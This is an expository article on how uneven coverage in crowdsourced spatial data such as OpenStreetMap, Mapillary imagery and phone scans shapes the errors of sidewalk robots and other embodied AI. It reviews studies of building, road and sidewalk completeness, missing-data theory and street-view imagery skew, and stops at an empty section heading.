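# Uneven spatial coverage in crowdsourced data and the robustness of embodied AI

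## Crowdsourced spatial data and the agents that use it

Crowdsourced spatial data are location-tagged maps, images, scans and sightings contributed by many people, mostly from places they chose themselves. Volunteers draw streets and footpaths into OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free world map that anyone can edit. Drivers and walkers upload street photographs, players of phone games film statues, and birdwatchers log birds. Coverage is uneven, so one neighbourhood can have every bench mapped while the next has only its roads. Embodied agents (robots, vehicles and simulated agents that perceive a place and act in it) now learn from these data and also consult them while moving. A robot may therefore make mistakes on a street because volunteers chose to map other places. Little direct evidence traces the whole process from volunteers' choices to robots' mistakes, though researchers have studied the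 separate steps in some detail.

*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what would happen to a sidewalk robot in a district where mappers have drawn the streets but few of the crossings. It describes a system built at ETH Zurich in which a four-legged robot with wheels for feet fetches a walking route from Google and replans it on OSM's pedestrian network, so that the route uses sidewalks and mapped crossings. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (which takes images and text and outputs text) processes the directions, a satellite image and recent camera pictures, and issues a short command such as "Cross the road". A second vision-language model draws a path for that command on the camera image, and a controller follows the path around obstacles.

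Now suppose OSM lacks the zebra crossing right in front of the robot. The planner can send the robot round by some other crossing that OSM does contain, or it can return a route that leaves the crossing out, a fault that Patel and colleagues list among the system's limitations. The camera may well show the stripes. But the prompt instructs the model to work out *which* manoeuvre comes next from the directions and the map, and to use the camera for *when*. A rule on the robot also rejects any crossing command while the next crossing on the route is more than 10 metres ahead. So the robot would probably pass by an unmapped crossing even with the stripes in full view. (That is an inference from the design. The team ran its trials in Zurich and in a simulation of Zurich's old town, and did not test a badly mapped district.)

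### What each record contains

Steve Coast founded OSM in 2004 (Sun, Meng and colleagues, *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008–2024)*, 2026), and more than ten million people have since contributed. According to *Generation of Indoor Open Street Maps for Robot Navigation from CAD Files* (2025), it is the de facto standard map for outdoor robotics. An OSM record is a point, line or area with coordinates and descriptive tags. For a crossing, the mapping guide from OpenSidewalks, a University of Washington project, asks for a line across the roadway from curb to curb, tagged as a footway and a crossing. Many mappers instead leave a single point in the middle of the street, which a program that looks only for lines will miss. For *Scaling Pedestrian Crossing Analysis to 100 U.S. Cities* (2025), researchers had to build lines from such points, and in some cities those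 lines made up more than half of all the crossings they had.

Volunteers no longer do all of this work. Meta coordinates street photography and OSM editing in selected cities to improve walking directions, arguing that map makers have concentrated on cars. *Sidewalk Stewards* (Cobeli, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that sidewalk maps have had nothing comparable to the decades of public and commercial investment in road maps, or to the GPS traces from millions of drivers used to correct them.

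Street-level photographs come largely from Mapillary, a platform where people upload pictures taken on foot, by bicycle or from a car. It held over two billion images when Ho, Zou and colleagues (2024) used it for *Map It Anywhere (MIA)*. Each record contains the photograph, its coordinates, the time, and details of the camera and its orientation.

Players of Pokémon Go could choose to submit phone scans, which are short videos of public landmarks such as libraries or statues, and typically earned a reward in the game. Niantic Spatial, a company that split off from the game's maker, used these scans to build its first visual positioning system, which finds a device's position by matching its camera view to stored images or a 3D model. Niantic Spatial (2026) announced in March that it would supply the system to Coco Robotics for streets where GPS fails. Coco runs roughly 1,000 delivery robots,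 as Gioino (2026) reported in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map*. Scan locations were hardly random, since the games steered players towards particular points of interest, as TechSpot noted in *Pokémon Go's AR data has been turned into centimeter-accurate navigation*.

It is unclear how much the current system still relies on players' scans. The company told Gioino that "no single source defines the model" and that the model increasingly uses customers' own data. Science News Explores reported in *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities* that the system is accurate to the centimetre where detailed scans exist and also works near landmarks that nobody has scanned. The company keeps secret the source of the coarser data it uses for those unscanned landmarks.

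A wildlife sighting is the most basic record of all. In the simplest schemes, it includes a species, a location and perhaps a photograph as evidence, according to Pocock, Adriaens and colleagues (2023) in *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management*.

Some robot fleets use company-collected maps. *Robots and road users* (Starship, 2022) explains that Starship maps every delivery area in advance and that its robots cross roads only at places on that map. *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington* (Egitto, 2026) describes a similar effort by Avride in Arlington, Virginia, in the spring of 2026, with a robot charting the streets and sidewalks within a two-mile radius. Company maps have gaps too, but those gaps follow the firm's plans, so results about these fleets are at best indirect evidence about crowdsourced data.

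### Coverage, completeness and sampling effort

People often run these three words together. Coverage says which places have any data at all. Completeness is the share of the real features in a place that the data contain. Sampling effort is the amount of observing or mapping that people did there, whatever they found. An invented city with four districts shows how far they can come apart:

| District | Mapping visits | Real crossings | Crossings in the data | Completeness |
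|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| East | 40 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| South | 2 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| West | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Coverage is three districts out of four, but completeness over the whole city is 22 crossings out of 62, or about 35%. South and West have identical records (two visits, two crossings), yet one district is almost entirely unmapped and the other is fully mapped. Telling them apart requires a check against another source. *REST* (2026), a study of walking routes with places to sit, made such a check for Mannheim and found that 97.6% of the official street length lay within 10 metres of OSM's walking network.

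Knowing the effort still helps, because it shows how strongly a zero suggests absence. North has a zero because nobody looked there, whereas a zero after forty visits would mean that there was probably nothing to find.

Contributors tend to record more where they can easily go, such as near roads, paths and towns, a pattern known as access skew. Ecologists call such places "accessible", which can mislead readers who know the word from street design. Here it means easy for contributors to reach and has nothing to do with ramps or step-free routes. The same word in the full title of *REST* refers to the needs of people on foot. A stepped path beside a car park is highly accessible to a mapper in the ecologists' sense, but wheelchair users and many robots can't use it.

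### Why a record is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing, using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced. Bowler, Boyd and colleagues (2024) applied this scheme to wildlife records in *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, and it works just as well for data on crossings.

Suppose a server fault deletes a random tenth of the crossings in a map. The remaining crossings are a smaller but fair sample, and the lost ones are missing completely at random. Suppose instead that mappers add crossings mostly near railway stations, where crossings with signals are also more common. The map then overstates the share of the city's crossings that have signals. An analyst who knows how far each street is from a station can correct for this by comparing streets at similar distances, provided that distance accounts for the whole difference between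 recorded and unrecorded crossings. Statisticians call this missing at random, although the gaps are not random. The term means only that the available data explain them.

Then suppose that mappers overlook crossings whose paint has worn away, and that no data set records the state of the paint. Whether a crossing gets mapped now depends on its own condition, and the analyst has no data to correct for the omissions. These crossings are missing not at random, which means that they are missing for reasons connected with the place or feature itself, so the recorded part misrepresents the whole.

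Two points from Bowler and colleagues apply directly here. First, no test on the data alone can establish that records are missing not at random, because the evidence would be in the missing records. Second, whether a data set is biased depends on how it is used. A map with sparse coverage beyond the ring road is harmless to a delivery firm that stays in the city centre, but it becomes a problem if the firm expands outward.

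In *From Missingness to Motivation*, Ackland and Basiri argue that OSM's gaps are missing not at random because volunteers decide what to add. Volunteers like to use local knowledge, and most of the motivated and capable ones live in Europe or North America, so a feature's location affects its chance of being mapped. Under the stricter definition, this doesn't quite show that the gaps are missing not at random, because an analyst can know and adjust for location, and a gap that location fully explained would count as missing at random. Ackland and Basiri also point out that OSM's contributors are disproportionately male and highly educated, and that their tastes may shape what they map in any location, which is harder to adjust for. In practice, the gaps are probably a mixture of both kinds, as Bowler and colleagues also conclude about wildlife data.

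### How the data reach an agent

The data reach an agent as training images, as training labels, or as a map that it consults during operation.

Patel and colleagues trained their path-drawing model largely on street images from Mapillary, starting from 51,907 image sequences from 182 cities and regions. They capped each city's share of the selected episodes at 8%. This keeps the most photographed cities from dominating, but it does not add coverage of cities with no photographs.

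Ho and colleagues wanted a model that turns a single street photograph into a bird's-eye-view map, a top-down map of the roads, sidewalks and other surfaces around the camera. They paired about 1.2 million Mapillary photographs with maps rendered from OSM, which served as training labels (the correct answers that a model learns to reproduce) in place of maps drawn by paid annotators. The labels have six classes, including sidewalks and crossings. They found that OSM "often does not encode critical sidewalk geometry", so their software infers sidewalks that the map lacks. A crossing missing from OSM would presumably be labeled as plain road, even when the paired photograph shows its stripes. Ackland and Basiri argue more generally, without an experiment, that a gap is fairly easy to see in a map but much harder to find once a model has learned from that map.

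In the opening case, crowdsourced data reaches the robot through the map it consults during operation. A store of scans for visual positioning plays a similar role, since the robot needs something to match its camera view against. People can fill gaps in either by hand if the area is small. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) uses an OSM network of a few blocks of central Stockholm that was refined by hand before planning, which was feasible because it had only 65 sidewalk segments and 34 crossings.

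One robot can depend on all of these at once. The Zurich team used Mapillary for training images and OSM both for routes and for choosing training examples. A turn counted as a junction turn only if OSM showed at least three walkable ways meeting within 10 metres. If nobody has mapped a junction's footpaths, a turn there cannot enter the training data as a junction turn, though it may still be included as an ordinary bend. These uses also differ in how corrections take effect. When a volunteer adds a missing crossing to OSM, a planner can use it after loading the new map, but a trained model keeps the old error until somebody retrains it.

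Vision-language models make it harder to trace the causes of errors. The Zurich system uses an off-the-shelf general model, without further training, to issue commands. The model made a critical error, one that would have ended the mission, in 5.1% of 957 decisions replayed from the system's logs. That rate reflects how a general model interprets directions and pictures, and it does not isolate the effect of a mapping gap.

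### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose that most training photographs come from city centres and the robot works in a suburb. The robot's camera records more driveways and fewer shopfronts than the training photographs show, but the correct label for a driveway is the same in both places. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each correct answer given the input, stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) uses the standard example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists sampling bias among the causes of covariate shift, and a clear example of that bias is letting contributors choose where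 to take photographs.

Missing labels change the relation between the image and the correct answer in the training data, so the problem is no longer covariate shift alone. For example, a striped crossing may be labeled "crossing" in one district and "road" in the next. Adding more photographs with the same faulty labels would not fix this.

The looser term, "out of distribution", describes inputs unlike a model's training data. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it has no agreed precise definition. They add that a model can fail on rare inputs even when training and deployment conditions match, because it was trained on too few examples of them. Hodge and colleagues note that a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the conditions a European car was designed for, while a rare European sign lies within them but hardly appears in the training data. An under-mapped district in a robot's delivery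 area resembles the rare sign because the operator intends to serve it. Researchers can test how a model performs in such places with a geographic split, which divides the data so that training and test places do not overlap.

### Why wildlife records belong in the comparison

People who record sightings of beetles and birds choose where to go in much the same way as mappers do, although robots seldom learn from their records. Bowler and colleagues describe many records near roads and towns and few in remote country. Gaps in these records are also ambiguous, as they are in maps. If nobody reports an invasive hornet from a valley, the hornet may be absent, or nobody may have been there to see it, a problem that Pocock and colleagues point out for invasive species generally.

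Ecologists have worked on uneven coverage for decades and have the most developed statistics for it. Part of their advantage comes from how they collect data. They use unstructured recording, where people report what they like from wherever they like, but they also run structured schemes with a fixed protocol at selected sites. In semistructured schemes, volunteers choose the place but follow a protocol, such as searching for a set length of time. These protocols provide a measure of effort and records of searches that found nothing. Ecologists can then thin out records from over-recorded places, give more weight to records from under-recorded ones, or estimate the missing values.

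Ecologists' weighting methods only partly suit robots. An ecologist usually wants to know something about a whole region, such as whether a species is declining, and weighting can correct a regional average without new sightings. A robot at the kerb needs to find a particular crossing, and reweighting can't add a missing crossing to its map. Training is closer to the ecologist's problem, since a model typically learns by reducing its average error over many examples, and weighting can change that average.

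## Where OpenStreetMap is complete and where it is not

OSM's completeness depends on the type of feature as much as on the place. The same city can have nearly all of its roads in the map, a quarter of its buildings and almost none of its kerbs. Researchers know the most about building coverage, because official registers and aerial images let them check thousands of cities at once. Sidewalks and crossings matter more to a delivery robot, but researchers usually have no reference data to check them against. The studies of OSM's completeness did not involve embodied agents.

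### Estimating the missing buildings

*A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* (Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of the building stock in 13,189 cities was in OSM. A city here means a cluster of one-kilometre squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 50,000 inhabitants in total. About 3.5 billion people, roughly half of humanity, live in these cities. The study leaves out small towns and the countryside.

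Nobody has a full count of the world's buildings to compare OSM with. The team did have reference data for 6,633 of the cities, some from governments and some from Microsoft, which extracts building outlines from aerial images with machine learning. They used these data to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. (Each tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether a square has more than 5,000 residents.) For each square, the inputs were the population, the brightness of lights at night, the land cover, the length of the main roads, and a regional development index that combines health, education and living standards. The output was the ground area of the buildings. The trained model could then predict building area for all 13,189 cities, and completeness followed from a division:

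completeness = building area in OSM ÷ predicted building area

If the model predicts two square kilometres of buildings and OSM contains half a square kilometre, completeness is 25%. One line in the paper's methods inverts this ratio. The team compared areas because counts are less reliable. Some data sets record a terrace of ten houses as one building, while OSM usually records ten.

Neighbouring squares resemble each other. If the team had picked test squares at random, most would have lain next to training squares, and the model would have looked better than it was. So they grouped the squares by location into 20 blocks, trained the model on 19, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every block had served as the test. This is spatial cross-validation, a repeated form of the geographic split.

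For single squares, the model accounted for about three quarters of the variation in building area (r² = 0.74). Errors in single squares partly cancel over a whole city, and the paper's results table gives an r² of 0.90 for city completeness, with a mean absolute error of 5.5 percentage points. The paper's text gives an r² of 0.84 and an error of 6.7 points, without explaining the difference. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell a well-mapped city from a nearly blank one. The error was largest in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 9.1 points, and smallest in South Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa, at 2.4. Those low errors are weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because the completeness ratio is close to zero wherever OSM contains almost no buildings, whatever the model predicts.

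Several weaknesses would make OSM look more complete than it is. One input, the length of the main roads, comes from OSM, so the model probably predicts too few buildings where volunteers have mapped too few roads. Microsoft's reference data miss some buildings. The data on population, lights and land cover describe 2020, while the OSM data are from January 2023, and some cities grew quickly in between. In the tests, however, the model tended to underestimate completeness slightly in Sub-Saharan Africa and North America. The team had no reference data for China, so it could not estimate the error there.

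### Results by region

OpenStreetMap contained more than 80% of the building area in 1,848 cities, between 20% and 80% in 2,178, and less than 20% in 9,163. About 48% of the urban population lived in cities below 20%, and 16% in cities above 80%.

The average city stood at 24%. That average gives a town of 60,000 people the same weight as a megacity, and small cities tend to be less complete. Those with fewer than 200,000 people averaged 23%, against 41% for those with more than 1.5 million. Differences between regions were larger:

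| Region | Cities | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 1,351 | 71% |
| North America | 378 | 64% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,421 | 30% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1,073 | 20% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 3,068 | 20% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 901 | 12% |
| South Asia | 3,997 | 9% |

Completeness varied considerably between countries within these averages. Cities in Tanzania and Uganda were mapped much more completely than cities in Ethiopia, and cities in Indonesia and the Philippines were mapped more completely than those in neighbouring Southeast Asian countries.

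According to Herfort and colleagues, Chinese legislation prevents OSM mapping, and the country's nearly blank cities lower the East Asian average. More enthusiasm among volunteers would not fill this gap, because its cause is legal. However, map users can know about it in advance, unlike a gap in an overlooked neighbourhood in Texas.

### Development and humanitarian mapping

The regional table's apparent pattern of better maps in richer places did not hold when Herfort and colleagues sorted the cities by the development index of their region. The last column below is a rough calculation from their figures that subtracts the share of building data that came from organised humanitarian mapping.

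| Development index | Cities | Average completeness | Humanitarian share | Completeness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,289 | 28% | 52.3% | about 13% |
| Medium | 4,960 | 15% | 30.3% | about 10% |
| High | 3,883 | 17% | 15.8% | about 14% |
| Very high | 1,967 | 59% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Cities in the least developed regions were mapped more completely than cities in the two development classes above them. The team attributes this to humanitarian mapping, in which online volunteers from around the world map buildings and roads for aid workers. Médecins Sans Frontières, for example, used OSM during the 2014 Ebola response in Guinea. Across Sub-Saharan Africa, humanitarian projects supplied about half of the building data.

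The calculation in the last column is crude, because the humanitarian shares refer to building area while the averages refer to cities, and other volunteers might have mapped some of the same buildings later. It still supports the team's explanation, since removing the humanitarian contribution brings the lowest class down to about the level of the next two. It also suggests that completeness would not rise steadily with development even without the humanitarian projects. Three of the four classes would be between 10% and 14% complete, and the highest would be at 58%. A robotics firm that used national wealth to guess how complete the map is would therefore do reasonably well for the highest class and badly for the other three.

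### Two measures of unevenness

Herfort and colleagues used two numbers to describe how uneven the map is, and the numbers capture different things.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, here measures the extent to which mapped and missing buildings are in different cities. It is 0 if every city is equally complete, and 1 if every city is either fully mapped or not mapped at all. The team found a value of 0.8, the same as for a world with two equally large cities where OSM contains 90% of the buildings in one and 10% in the other.

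The Gini coefficient takes no account of where the cities are. Moran's I does, by measuring whether neighbours resemble each other:

I = Σ zᵢnᵢ ÷ Σ zᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the completeness of city i minus the average of all cities, and nᵢ is the average of z over the city's neighbours, weighted towards nearer ones. If well-mapped cities have well-mapped neighbours and poorly mapped cities have poorly mapped ones, the products zᵢnᵢ are positive and I is high. If a city's completeness is unrelated to that of its neighbours, I is close to zero.

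Both the Gini coefficient and Moran's I are needed because the Gini coefficient doesn't measure where the gaps are. Suppose that volunteers have mapped half of a city. The Gini coefficient is the same whether they mapped the eastern half or alternate squares, like the white squares of a chessboard, but Moran's I is high for the first pattern and low for the second. A robot operator would much prefer the first, because the robots could stay in the east. With the chessboard pattern, almost any trip of more than a kilometre would run into a gap.

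Between 2008 and 2014, Moran's I for the world's cities rose sharply because mappers favoured cities near others that they had already mapped well. It then fell from 0.71 in 2014 to 0.56 in 2023 as mapping reached more distant regions. Clustering kept growing within every region except North America, though. Moran's I rose from 0.23 in 2010 to 0.65 in 2023 in Europe and Central Asia, and from 0.12 in 2014 to 0.32 in 2023 in Sub-Saharan Africa. The global Gini coefficient had also been falling, but it stagnated from 2019 and began to rise again in 2021.

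### Unevenness inside cities

The team calculated the same two numbers for the squares inside each of roughly 4,700 larger cities, and sorted the cities into types. These are their examples:

| City | Completeness | Gini | Moran's I | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faisalabad | 2% | 0.90 | 0.09 | nearly blank, a few scattered buildings |
| Guadalajara | 10% | 0.79 | 0.23 | a few well-mapped spots |
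| Las Vegas | 26% | 0.79 | 0.50 | a few complete neighbourhoods, the rest largely blank |
| Abidjan | 71% | 0.80 | 0.57 | large complete areas, whole neighbourhoods missing |
| Paris | 95% | 0.69 | 0.15 | almost complete, a few scattered gaps |

City averages can hide large local gaps in OpenStreetMap, as in Las Vegas and Abidjan. The map contains 26% of the buildings in Las Vegas, but a given street probably has nearly all of its buildings mapped or nearly none. Abidjan's 71% looks decent, yet a robot sent to one of the missing neighbourhoods would be working from a blank map. The low figure for Las Vegas, in one of the richest countries, is also another reason not to rely on wealth to predict how complete the map is.

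Paris has a high Gini coefficient even though its map is nearly complete, because the few buildings missing from OSM are concentrated in a few grid squares. The coefficient measures that concentration regardless of how many buildings are missing, so it should always be read alongside the completeness figure. Paris also shows how quickly a city can be mapped, since almost 80% of its buildings were added to OSM between 2010 and 2013.

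### Changes since 2023

HeiGIT, the Heidelberg institute where Herfort works, has repeated the study with sixteen more months of OSM data, up to May 2024. Its *Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data* reports that average completeness rose by 2.8% in that time, more slowly than in earlier years. It is unclear whether this means percentage points. HeiGIT also gives the first study's average as 21%, while the published paper gives 24%. This discrepancy is about as large as the reported growth, so the global trend is rather uncertain.

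Among cities larger than 150 square kilometres, Lagos improved the most, and 13 of the 20 fastest improvers were in Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East or North Africa. Montreal gained 37.9%, while some other large Canadian cities stayed at around 50%. Anyone planning to use OSM in a particular city should check that city's current data, because a 2023 figure could be badly out of date in Lagos but still about right elsewhere.

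### Roads

OSM began as a road map, and its roads are much more complete than its buildings. Ackland and Basiri cite a 2017 paper by Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball titled *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*. According to *A Generalized Framework for Measuring Pedestrian Accessibility around the World* (2021), road completeness in urban areas is very high and compares well with official data where those exist. In *Urban Science Beyond Samples*, Boeing (2026) built street-network models from OSM for 10,351 urban areas in 189 countries, which shows that OSM has roads nearly everywhere, though not that it has all of them.

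OSM still lacks most of the roads in some cities. Herfort and colleagues checked whether the growth of each city's road network in OSM had begun to level off. In about 10% of the cities in South Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa, and about 6% in Sub-Saharan Africa, road mapping was still at an initial stage.

Companies have contributed a lot to OSM's roads but very little to its buildings. Corporate mappers edited nearly 20% of the global road network, according to earlier research that Herfort and colleagues cite, but they made less than 2% of the building edits worldwide and about 0.1% of those in cities. They are mostly interested in what drivers need. Mapbox, a company that sells maps and navigation software, announced on OSM's forum that its team would work on speed limits, turn restrictions, turn lanes and one-way streets, using internal tools that find errors from GPS traces.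 *Global contributors, local maps*, a 2026 study of the small town of Othello in Washington state, found a similar pattern. Mapbox, Meta, Microsoft and Telenav corrected the positions and connections of roads there, and Microsoft and Telenav mainly added driveways and parking lots.

HeiGIT's summary of *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (2025) describes a growing practice in which AI proposes roads and people check them, and says OpenStreetMap contributors have mixed feelings about it.

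A road can appear in OpenStreetMap without tags that describe it. *highway2vec* (2023) examined driveable roads in a sample of cities around the world and found a surface tag on 51% of road segments, a speed limit on 40% and a number of lanes on 30%. A robot with small wheels needs to know where there are cobbles or gravel, but about half of these segments had no surface tag.

Building tags are just as patchy. *Quality of crowdsourced geospatial building information* (Biljecki, Chow and Lee, 2023) examined 507 million buildings and found that the completeness of their tags ranged from poor to very high. Contributors most often record the number of floors and the type of building, which they can see from the street or in a photograph. They seldom record the year of construction, and few have mapped interiors, which limits OSM's use for indoor robots. The floor counts and building types they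 do record are mostly correct, so the main problem with the tags is missing data.

Differences in tagging may also have cultural causes. ACM CSCW, a conference on collaborative computing, says one of its 2025 papers, Yaxuan Yin's *Beyond "Geo" HCI*, shows how automation, education, diversity and politics shape the road-safety tags in OSM. Licia Capra's earlier *Mind the Map* hinted at this. According to The Living Library's summary, it found strong correlations between the way people take part in OSM and their country's culture and wealth. These correlations can't settle the cause, because countries that differ in culture also differ in many other ways, but they do give a reason to expect that two equally wealthy cities with equally good road lines could have quite different tags.

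### Sidewalks, crossings and kerbs

OSM contributors can map a sidewalk as a separate line beside the street or as a tag on the street's own line, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki. The tag records that a sidewalk exists but provides no line for a robot to follow. *How did the mapper cross the road?*, a 2025 State of the Map Europe conference talk, notes that mappers often mix the two styles within one area, which makes the data tricky to use.

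The choice between drawing sidewalks as separate lines and tagging them on the street also distorts comparisons between countries. *Sidewalks by popularity* (Hungerburg, 2021) found that 60% of the length of the world's separately drawn sidewalks was in the United States, with a quarter of the world total on the East Coast alone. Elsewhere the two styles were about equally common. A program that reads only separate lines would therefore miss tagged sidewalks on many European streets.

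Calculating completeness also requires knowing how many sidewalks exist, and usually nobody does. *Towards Global-Scale Crowd+AI Techniques to Map and Assess Sidewalks* (2022) cites a survey of 178 US cities by Deitz and colleagues, which found that only 36 published sidewalk data and only 18 published the locations of curb ramps. The OSM contributor kumakyoo did not know the total for Germany either, so *Coverage of Sidewalks in Germany* (2025) instead measures how many streets have a tag that states whether there is a sidewalk. This works only because one can fairly assume that OSM already contains every German street.

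The same shortage explains why nobody seems to have produced a global estimate for sidewalks like the one for buildings. A random forest must be trained on thousands of cities where completeness is already known. Cobeli and colleagues report that completeness varies dramatically between cities, neighbourhoods and income levels, and that historically underserved communities are consistently underrepresented, but they do not give a global figure.

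Mannheim is a well-mapped exception. *REST* compared footpaths there as well as streets, and found that 92.6% of the official length of footpaths and shared cycle paths lay within 10 metres of OSM's walking network. Only 81.3% of OSM's network lay that close to an official line. The mismatches included small pedestrian links that OSM contains and the official map leaves out, so OSM was probably the better map for walking routes.

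That result is good for pedestrians but weaker for robots. A sidewalk often runs within 10 metres of the middle of the road, so a street that OSM shows as a single line could pass this test even if neither sidewalk is mapped. The comparison also didn't cover crossings or kerbs.

Finer details are even scarcer. *UrbanVGGT* (2026), which estimates sidewalk widths from street photographs, found no existing widths in OSM for any of the street segments it covered in New York, São Paulo and Nairobi. A robot deciding whether it has room to pass a wheelchair user on those segments could not get the sidewalk width from OSM.

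The building figures may be a poor guide to sidewalk coverage, particularly in African cities. Remote volunteers can trace a roof from a satellite image, but they can hardly see a kerb or the state of the paving. A city where humanitarian mappers have drawn every building could easily have no sidewalks in OSM. However, OSM is unlikely to include kerbs in places where it lacks even the buildings.

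### How gaps affect who contributes

Volunteers' preferences explain many of the gaps, and Ackland and Basiri add that the gaps in turn influence who volunteers. They draw on a 2013 survey in which Budhathoki and Haythornthwaite asked more than 400 OSM contributors to rate possible motives from 1 to 7. Providing accurate information from local knowledge averaged 6.01, correcting errors near home 5.94, the freedom to choose which areas to map 5.50 and money 2.14. People with the higher-rated motives will mostly improve the places where they live, which tend to have good maps already. Ackland and Basiri therefore argue that OSM data are missing not at random.

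Most people discover OSM when the map is already partly drawn. Someone notices that a path near home is missing and opens an account to add it, which fills the local gap. But contributing also requires a computer, some skill and free time, and people with all three tend to live in the same kinds of places. Over longer distances, recruitment therefore favours regions that already have many contributors. Ackland and Basiri conclude that local knowledge reduces the bias within a neighbourhood but reinforces it between regions.

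Earlier research found that OpenStreetMap edits increase rapidly after a building fire, which improves the map of that spot. However, existing contributors are more likely to hear of fires in Western and urban areas, so these edits also widen the difference between places.

A map that is already mostly complete can also fail to attract newcomers. In 2008, contributors imported the US government's road data into OSM in bulk. Critics objected to the quality of the data, and some also worried that the import would leave beginners with no easy first edits. Ackland and Basiri suggest that new contributors in well-mapped countries may now turn to distant places because so little is left to add at home. That would counteract the regional bias.

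Some of the measured patterns fit this account. Mappers favoured cities near well-mapped ones until 2014, and clustering within most regions kept growing after that. In Othello, 122 people had edited the map, but only two had done so on more than ten days, and some of the editors with the most detailed local knowledge had edited on a single day. We would expect this if people join to correct one error and then leave.

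However, this explanation fits the evidence only loosely. Cities could also cluster because neighbouring cities share a law, a mapping club or a government that releases open data. The fall in global clustering after 2014 also shows that organised projects can outweigh the tendency, at least for buildings. Ackland and Basiri doubt that such projects last, because they bring edits to a place without bringing resident contributors. HeiGIT's update is ambiguous on this point. HeiGIT describes completeness in the least developed regions as fairly constant and takes this as a sign of one-off mapping events, but also reports that those regions gained 3.5%, more than the regions of medium or high development.

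Ackland and Basiri offer a theory without new data, and the survey behind it is more than ten years old. They plan to test it by checking whether newcomers make their first edits where the map is poor and whether those edits cluster after local events.

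## Where street photographs and phone scans come from

A volunteer in Heidelberg can draw a building in Lagos from a satellite image, but somebody has to walk or drive down a street to photograph it. Street photographs and phone scans therefore come from places where people already go with a camera, or where a company or a game sends them.

Mapillary's contributors choose the street, the time of day and the camera, so a commuter who records every trip to work could add hundreds of pictures of one road and none of the roads that branch off it. Google collects most Street View images itself, using camera cars that follow the company's plans. Fan, Feng and Biljecki (2025) review earlier research on both services in *Coverage and bias of street view imagery in mapping the urban environment*. Google often photographs either most of a city's roads or none of them. Mapillary reaches fewer cities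 and covers less of their road networks.

The same review reports much more imagery from Europe and North America than from the poorer parts of Latin America and Africa, and more from cities than from small towns. Within cities, photographers are more likely to visit streets with heavy traffic, dense population or wealthier residents. Informal settlements often have no roads that cars can use, so surveys by car miss them. These findings come from a mix of commercial and volunteer imagery, so they may not hold equally for Mapillary.

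### How evenly the photographs are spread

Most coverage studies check whether a street has any photograph at all. Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025), in *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, looked instead at how the photographs were distributed. They collected the locations of Google and Mapillary images in 28 cities, including Los Angeles, Lagos, Lima, Nairobi and Tokyo. They left out China and North Africa, where there was too little imagery to compare. For each city they also worked out where the images would be if photographers had covered every driveable street in OSM equally often. Then they subtracted this even spread from the real one, square kilometre by square kilometre. Roughly:

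difference = share of the city's images in a square − share of its road length in that square

A square with 10% of a city's roads but 4% of a provider's images from that city is undersampled, even if it has thousands of images.

The team summarised each city with two numbers. The Earth Mover's Distance treats the images as piles of soil and measures how far one would have to carry the soil to level it out. It is high when the surplus is in one part of the city and the shortage in another, and low when they alternate street by street. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two densities point by point, however far apart the mismatches are, and Alpherts and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of skipped roads. With two providers in 28 cities there were 56 distributions to rank, and rank 1 is the most even:

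| City and provider | Rank by Kullback–Leibler | Rank by Earth Mover's Distance | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, Google | 8 | 6 | close to even |
| Los Angeles, Google | 4 | 46 | imagery across the city, but far more in some neighbourhoods |
| Singapore, Google | 54 | 16 | surpluses and shortages scattered throughout |
| Dakar, Mapillary | 55 | 51 | imagery almost only in the west |

Google covers about the same share of streets in Los Angeles as in Tokyo, but its Los Angeles images are much more concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. A suburban street in Beverly Hills can have 12 to 14 images, while a similar street in Compton may have four or five. Across the whole set of cities, the percentage of streets covered was almost useless for predicting how evenly the images were spread.

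People who build training sets can widen the gap between heavily and lightly photographed places. Some sets for place recognition (working out which known place a photograph shows) pair up photographs of the same spot, and n photographs give n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. A spot with 14 photographs gives 91 pairs and a spot with five gives ten, so a ratio of about three to one becomes about nine to one. Using only the newest photograph of each spot avoids this, but the photographs of rarely visited districts are then older, and a robot there is more likely to encounter a street that has changed.

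Both summary numbers have problems. The Earth Mover's Distance tends to be larger in larger cities because the distances within them are longer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can't be a clean measure of skipped roads, because Paris, with nearly complete Google coverage, scores about as badly as Accra, where Google covers only 40% of the streets. The maps of individual cities are probably more useful than the ranking.

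The paper is also inconsistent about whether Google or Mapillary has the lower Earth Mover's Distance. Its main results list both providers for Kyiv, Dakar and Singapore, and Google's distance there is between a seventh and a fourteenth of Mapillary's, but three cities are too few to settle the general question. Alpherts and colleagues say clearly that Mapillary covered less of most cities, and that its skews often just reflect which streets have any images.

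### Soweto and the centre of Amsterdam

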